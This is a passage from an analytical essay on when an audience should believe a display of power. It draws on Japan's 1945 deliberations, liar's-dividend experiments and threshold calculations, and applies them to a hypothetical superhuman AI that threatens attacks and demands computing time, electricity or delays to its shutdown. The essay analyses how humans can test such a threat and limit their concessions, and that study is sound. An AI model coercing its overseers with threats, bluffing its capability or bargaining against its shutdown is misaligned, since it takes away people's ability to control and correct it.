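People who could not build an atomic bomb had therefore verified one within two days, but their government took two more days to accept the result. An explosion high over Tokyo Bay would have left investigators no ruins or bodies to examine and perhaps no radioactive soil. Japan's leaders demanded an investigation even after losing a city, so they would probably have demanded one after seeing a flash. A test on land, with Nishina and his instruments among the witnesses, might have convinced them that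 the bomb was atomic, but they would have learned much less from it about how many more bombs there were.

### How many bombs were left?

Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the Americans could have enough nuclear material for only a few bombs, and that world opinion might stop them from using more. Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, later recalled thinking much the same. Their doubts came from Japan's own research, from which they had learned how slow and expensive the material was to produce.

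American Heritage concludes that Japan's leaders would have answered a single demonstration by asking to see two or more in a row. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected this. He thought ending the war would take two bombs, one to show that the weapon existed and another to suggest that the United States had an arsenal. The suggestion was a bluff, because only two or three bombs were available that August.

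The second explosion showed that the Americans had built more than one bomb, but not how many more they had. Toyoda was right that the stock was small, but this gave Japan little safety, because Groves expected to have another bomb ready by about 18 August and the factories were still running.

Marcus McDilda, an American fighter pilot, gave a much larger number. The Japanese shot him down near Osaka on 8 August and tortured him for information about the atomic bomb, which he knew nothing about. When an officer threatened to kill him, he said that the United States had a hundred atomic bombs and would next attack Tokyo and Kyoto. He is said to have picked them because they were the only Japanese cities he could name.

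Anami soon told his colleagues that the Americans might have more than a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next. Writers usually trace his figure to McDilda. If they are right, Anami, who had dismissed Truman's true announcement as propaganda, was now repeating a number McDilda had made up. Truman had an obvious motive to deceive Japan, while McDilda's confession may have looked like a secret the interrogators had uncovered. But a prisoner threatened with death will name a number whether or not he knows anything, so the confession was almost worthless as evidence.

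Accounts differ on whether the story mattered. The Evening Star (1946) carried an Associated Press report that a captured pilot had helped the Japanese decide to surrender. It cited the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, which described a rumour that an atomic bomb would fall on Tokyo on 12 August. The survey attributed the rumour to an unnamed B-29 pilot. McDilda flew a P-51, so the survey may contain an error or refer to another prisoner. Hasegawa writes that Anami's claim did not seem to change anyone's position.

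### What moved Japan's leaders

Historians still disagree about how much even the real bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think Hiroshima had a greater effect than the Soviet Union's entry into the war, which came three days later. They point out that on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, Hirohito told his foreign minister that the new weapon made it "less and less possible to continue the war" and that he wanted it to end soon.

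Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more. After Hiroshima, the foreign minister urgently asked Japan's ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviets would help negotiate peace, which suggests that the government still hoped to avoid the Allied terms. The Supreme War Council, the six men who had to agree on any surrender, did not meet until 9 August. News of the Nagasaki bomb arrived during that meeting and seemed to change nothing. When an interrogator asked Kawabe to choose between the two causes, he replied that the shocks had come too close together for him to say.

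American Heritage gives the bombs more weight than Hasegawa does, but it also gives weight to a third cause, the leaders' fear that hungry and exhausted civilians might turn against them. The navy minister called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they let the government surrender without admitting this fear.

The bombs may have mattered partly because they undermined Japan's military plan. Its army expected to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion that the United States would offer better terms. If the Americans could destroy cities one at a time from the air, they might never need to invade. But the Soviet attack ended the hope of help from Moscow, and Hasegawa thinks it would probably have been enough to make Japan surrender without the bombs. No one can test whether Japan would have surrendered without one of these events, and much of the testimony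 comes from men who had reputations to protect.

Disbelief explains only part of Japan's delay. Hasegawa notes that on 7 August most cabinet members thought the bomb was probably atomic, yet the government did not change its policy. Two days later the Supreme War Council split three to three over the terms of surrender, and Hirohito had to settle the matter. One reluctant member can block a body that must decide unanimously, so convincing most of its members that a display is real may achieve nothing.

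### Calling true evidence fake

Some people gain if others disbelieve a real display. A minister who had ignored warnings about an AI system might prefer to call footage of its first attack fake. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. Claims that something genuine is fake become more plausible as people learn more about fakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much politicians benefit from falsely calling a true story misinformation. In five online experiments in 2021 and 2022, 15,287 American adults read a text report or watched a video about one of four politicians who really had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then did not respond or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. When making that claim, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know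 what is true these days or blamed opponents.

Both claims worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false claim of misinformation. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment, the share fell from 58 to about 49 per cent. The claims improved opinions of the politician among supporters of both parties, but more among the politician's own. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a simple denial.

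The effect on belief was less consistent. Most of the experiments found no clear change. But in the last one, which used a more precise question, 44 per cent of people who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. A guilty politician can make that claim as easily as an innocent one, so it should have had little effect.

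Video was harder to deny. In three of the four comparisons, calling a genuine video fake brought no significant benefit. The exception was the claim that blamed opponents, in the later of the two video experiments. One possible explanation is that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between those experiments. The elections that had just taken place may also have contributed. These experiments predate today's video generators, and listeners in a more recent study were less likely than those in 2021 to recognise real voices as real, so video may well offer less protection against false denials now.

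The experiments are also limited as a guide to judging an AI system because they measured ordinary adults' opinions of politicians who had left office, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. But in one experiment, a fact-check could remove the dividend. An audience would therefore benefit from having a trusted witness ready to confirm a genuine display before anyone calls it fake.

Schiff and colleagues mention a case with much higher stakes. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been ill and out of sight for months when his government released a video to show that he was well. His stiff appearance led opponents to call it a deepfake, and the allegation helped provoke a failed military coup in January 2019. Nobody has produced good evidence that the video was fake. Bongo had suffered a stroke, which may explain his appearance. The soldiers may have wanted power anyway, but the video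 did not reassure people as the government had hoped.

### Sceptical forecasts that failed

An audience may also disbelieve a real capability because it had underestimated what was possible. Understanding AI collected several forecasts that looked wrong after the Riemann proof of November 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Prediction markets also gave low odds of an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

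One surprise does not show that the superforecasters were careless, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Someone who had said 50 per cent would have given the event five times the probability, so its occurrence is evidence for that person's judgement over theirs by a ratio of 5 to 1. People have also overestimated AI progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Failed forecasts attract more attention than successful ones, so a list of them is a biased sample of forecasts.

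Still, an audience that starts with a low estimate can remain unconvinced by good evidence. After a display with a likelihood ratio of 100, an audience that began 10 per cent sure the capability was real should be 92 per cent sure, one that began at 1 per cent should be about 50 per cent sure, and one that began at 0.1 per cent should be only 9 per cent sure. The low odds on the Riemann hypothesis did little harm because the computer checks were so strong that almost any starting estimate led to the same conclusion. Most claims about military power would come with much weaker evidence.

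Experts may be especially prone to this mistake when they have tried to do the same thing and failed. On 6 August 1945, British officers were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording them. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. He had worked on Germany's uranium project for years and knew how hard it was to separate enough material for a bomb. Further details on the radio that evening changed his mind, and about a week later he gave the others a lecture on how such a bomb could work. Nishina had failed at the same task, but recognised the American success at once. Both men had learned enough from their failures to judge the claim, and Heisenberg's experience misled him only while he knew little more than the announcement itself.

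### When to act on a display

Even an audience that has estimated the probabilities correctly must decide how sure it needs to be before giving way. Let *q* be the probability that the capability is real. Suppose giving way to a bluff would cost the audience *B* more than refusing, and defying a real capability would cost *R* more than giving way. The audience expects to lose (1 − *q*)*B* by giving way and *qR* by refusing. Giving way is better when

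*q* > *B* / (*B* + *R*)

Suppose yielding to a bluff means a loss of 20 and defying a real capability means a loss of 80. The threshold for yielding is then a probability of 20/(20 + 80), or 0.2, that the display is real. At that probability, both choices have an expected loss of 16. Above it, the audience should yield even if it thinks the display is probably a bluff.

The more an AI demands, the surer humans need to be that it is strong before they give in. In the earlier bargaining example, humans could expect 0.4 of the stake from fighting a weak AI and nothing from fighting a strong one. If the AI demanded 0.8, they would lose 0.2 by giving in to a weak AI or by fighting a strong one, so they would need to be at least 50 per cent sure it was strong before giving in. If it demanded 0.9, they would lose 0.3 by giving in to a weak AI and 0.1 by fighting a strong one, so the threshold would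 rise to 75 per cent.

The losses from a wrong decision also depend on who is deciding. Hasegawa argues that Japan's rulers were prepared to sacrifice millions more lives to preserve the imperial system. If they counted an unnecessary surrender as a loss of 80 and unnecessary fighting as a loss of 20, their threshold for surrendering was 0.8. A civilian in Tokyo might have reversed those values. This is one way leaders can believe a display and still refuse to act on it.

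Giving way may not save the audience either. If a strong sender is likely to take what it wants whatever the audience does, refusing adds less to the audience's loss. If giving way prevented only half of the loss of 80, for instance, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to one third.

The formula can mislead an audience when threats have no size limit. If the sender demands 20 and threatens a loss of 2 million, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000, and an audience that applied the rule mechanically would give in to almost anyone who made a large enough threat. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Part of the answer is to lower *q* as the threat grows, because larger threats are usually less likely to be true and are no harder for a bluffer to make. Nobody has a precise rule for how much to lower it. The audience should also account for the harm of attracting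 the next person who tries the same thing.

### How much bluffing a threshold invites

Suppose 10 per cent of senders are strong and all of them make a display, which weak senders can copy perfectly. If a share *b* of the weak senders also make it, the probability that a given display is real is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*b*)

With a threshold of 0.2, the audience should keep giving way until the probability that a display is real falls to 0.2, which happens when *b* is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Out of 1,000 senders, 100 would then be strong and 400 would be bluffing. Four in five displays would be false, but giving way would still be no worse than refusing.

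| Cost of yielding to a bluff | Cost of defying a real capability | Threshold | Share of weak senders who can bluff before the audience should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 100% |

The more an audience fears defying a real capability, the more bluffing it has to tolerate. In the last row, refusal isn't the better choice even if every weak sender bluffs.

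If more than 44 per cent of weak senders bluffed in the 20-and-80 case, the audience would refuse everyone and weak senders would have no reason to bluff. If fewer did, the audience would always give way and more weak senders would bluff. The two sides are in balance when the audience gives way just often enough that a weak sender gains nothing on average by bluffing. Suppose a successful bluff gains the sender 20 and a failed one loses it 5. The audience must then give way 20 per cent of the time, because 0.2 × 20 equals 0.8 × 5. It therefore refuses a strong sender whose display looks the same as a bluff four times out of five.

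This calculation assumes many senders, but an audience facing a superhuman AI might meet only one. In that case, the 10 per cent represents the audience's belief about that sender, and the 44 per cent represents how likely the audience thinks a weak sender would be to bluff. Neither side can learn the right frequencies from experience, so real behaviour could be far from the balance.

A test that weak senders usually fail changes the result much more than cleverer guessing does. Suppose strong senders always pass and weak ones pass 1 per cent of the time. Even if all 900 weak senders try, only 9 will pass, alongside the 100 strong ones. A sender that passes therefore has a 100/109 chance, or about 92 per cent, of being strong.

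| What the audience does | Total cost from 1,000 senders |
|---|---|
| Gives way to every display, so all weak senders bluff | 18,000 |
| Refuses every display | 8,000 |
| Gives way some of the time, at the balance described above | 8,000 |
| Gives way only to senders that pass the test | 180 |
| The same, if strong senders fail the test half the time | 4,180 |

The last row shows the danger of a test that is too hard. It keeps out nearly all bluffers, but the audience defies 50 senders that really are strong.

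A much poorer test would be enough to push belief above the threshold of 0.2. An audience that starts at 10 per cent needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 to reach it, and the verdict of a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time provides slightly more. So an audience that has far more to lose by defying a real capability may have to yield on weak evidence. To avoid this, it can look for better evidence or try to change what it stands to lose.

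### Precautions, further challenges and reversible concessions

Precautions reduce the harm from defying a real capability and also make bluffing harder. *The Franck Report* suggested that an ultimatum might let Japan evacuate a region instead of surrendering. A government facing a threat to its power grid could similarly move hospital patients, start backup generators and switch important equipment to manual control, then reverse these steps if nothing happened. If such measures cut the harm from defying a real capability from 80 to 30, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the share of weak senders who could bluff would fall from 44 to about 17 per cent.

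The audience can use any time it gains to set further challenges. If bluffers pass a short challenge one time in three and capable senders always pass, one success raises the audience's estimate of the probability that the capability is real from 10 to 25 per cent. A second success raises it to 50, a third to 75 and a fourth to 90, as long as a trick for passing one challenge does not help with the next. Several quick tests completed before a deadline may be more useful than one excellent test that would take too long.

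The audience can also offer something temporary. Suppose the sender wants a permanent transfer worth 20. The audience could instead provide something worth 2 each week for ten weeks, setting one of these short challenges after each instalment and stopping at the first failure. A bluffer would receive 3 on average, while a capable sender would receive the full 20. Depending on the sender, each instalment might be computing time or a one-week delay to a planned shutdown.

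But small concessions can attract more bluffers. If a mistaken concession loses only 2 and a mistaken refusal still loses 80, the threshold for conceding is about 2.4 per cent, and every weak sender has a reason to ask for a concession. A forfeitable deposit worth more than the first payment would discourage them.

The audience must also remain able to stop making concessions. Baliga and Sjöström call the situation where it can't *Ethelred's trap*, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Ethelred paid £10,000 in 991 and £48,000 in 1012, and a Danish king took his throne the following year. When wealth brings power, each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Baliga and Sjöström say a series of short-term deals may still avoid war, provided power grows gradually with wealth and the recipient can commit to peace at least briefly. By that reasoning, an audience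 might safely give an AI system a limited allowance of electricity but not control of the power station, because control could suddenly make the system much more powerful and the audience might be unable to take it back.

### A sender that will not wait

All of these responses take time, and a strong sender might attack instead of waiting. How much this matters depends on how convinced the audience already is. Suppose the audience would lose 80 if attacked during the delay, the same as if it defied a real capability, and would lose nothing from the wait itself. If no attack comes, the audience sets the test that weak senders pass 1 per cent of the time.

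| Probability that the capability is real | Better choice without waiting | Expected cost of that choice | Waiting is better if the chance that a strong sender attacks is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse | 8 | 98% |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 99% |
| 50% | Give way | 10 | 25% |
| 90% | Give way | 2 | 3% |

An audience that doubts the display has little to lose by waiting, because it would otherwise refuse the sender's demand and face the same attack. An audience that is 90 per cent sure the display is real should wait only if it is almost certain that the sender will wait too.

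A strong sender would often have good reason to wait. In the bargaining example, it gained about 0.1 of the stake more from a settlement than from a war, so it should accept a delay if it loses less than that by waiting. But humans could use the delay to cut off its electricity or repair the flaw it planned to exploit. They could offer to leave the power supply and the flaw alone until the test is over, though the sender would need some way to check that they had kept their word.

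A weak sender has a different reason to insist on a deadline, to avoid the test. As with a refusal to show proof, a refusal to wait suggests a bluff only if weak senders refuse more often than strong ones. Strong senders might refuse at least as often if the audience had an obvious way to use the delay against them.

Before any threat arrives, an audience can do some of the work of testing by choosing its witnesses, writing its challenges and deciding who has authority to accept the result. Japan had a capable investigator in Nishina, but no agreed process for making a decision based on his answer.

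The Americans allowed Japan only three days between the bombs. They had planned the second attack for 11 August but brought it forward to 9 August because forecasters expected bad weather. They were not waiting for the results of the investigation at Hiroshima, and nobody in Tokyo had asked for a delay.
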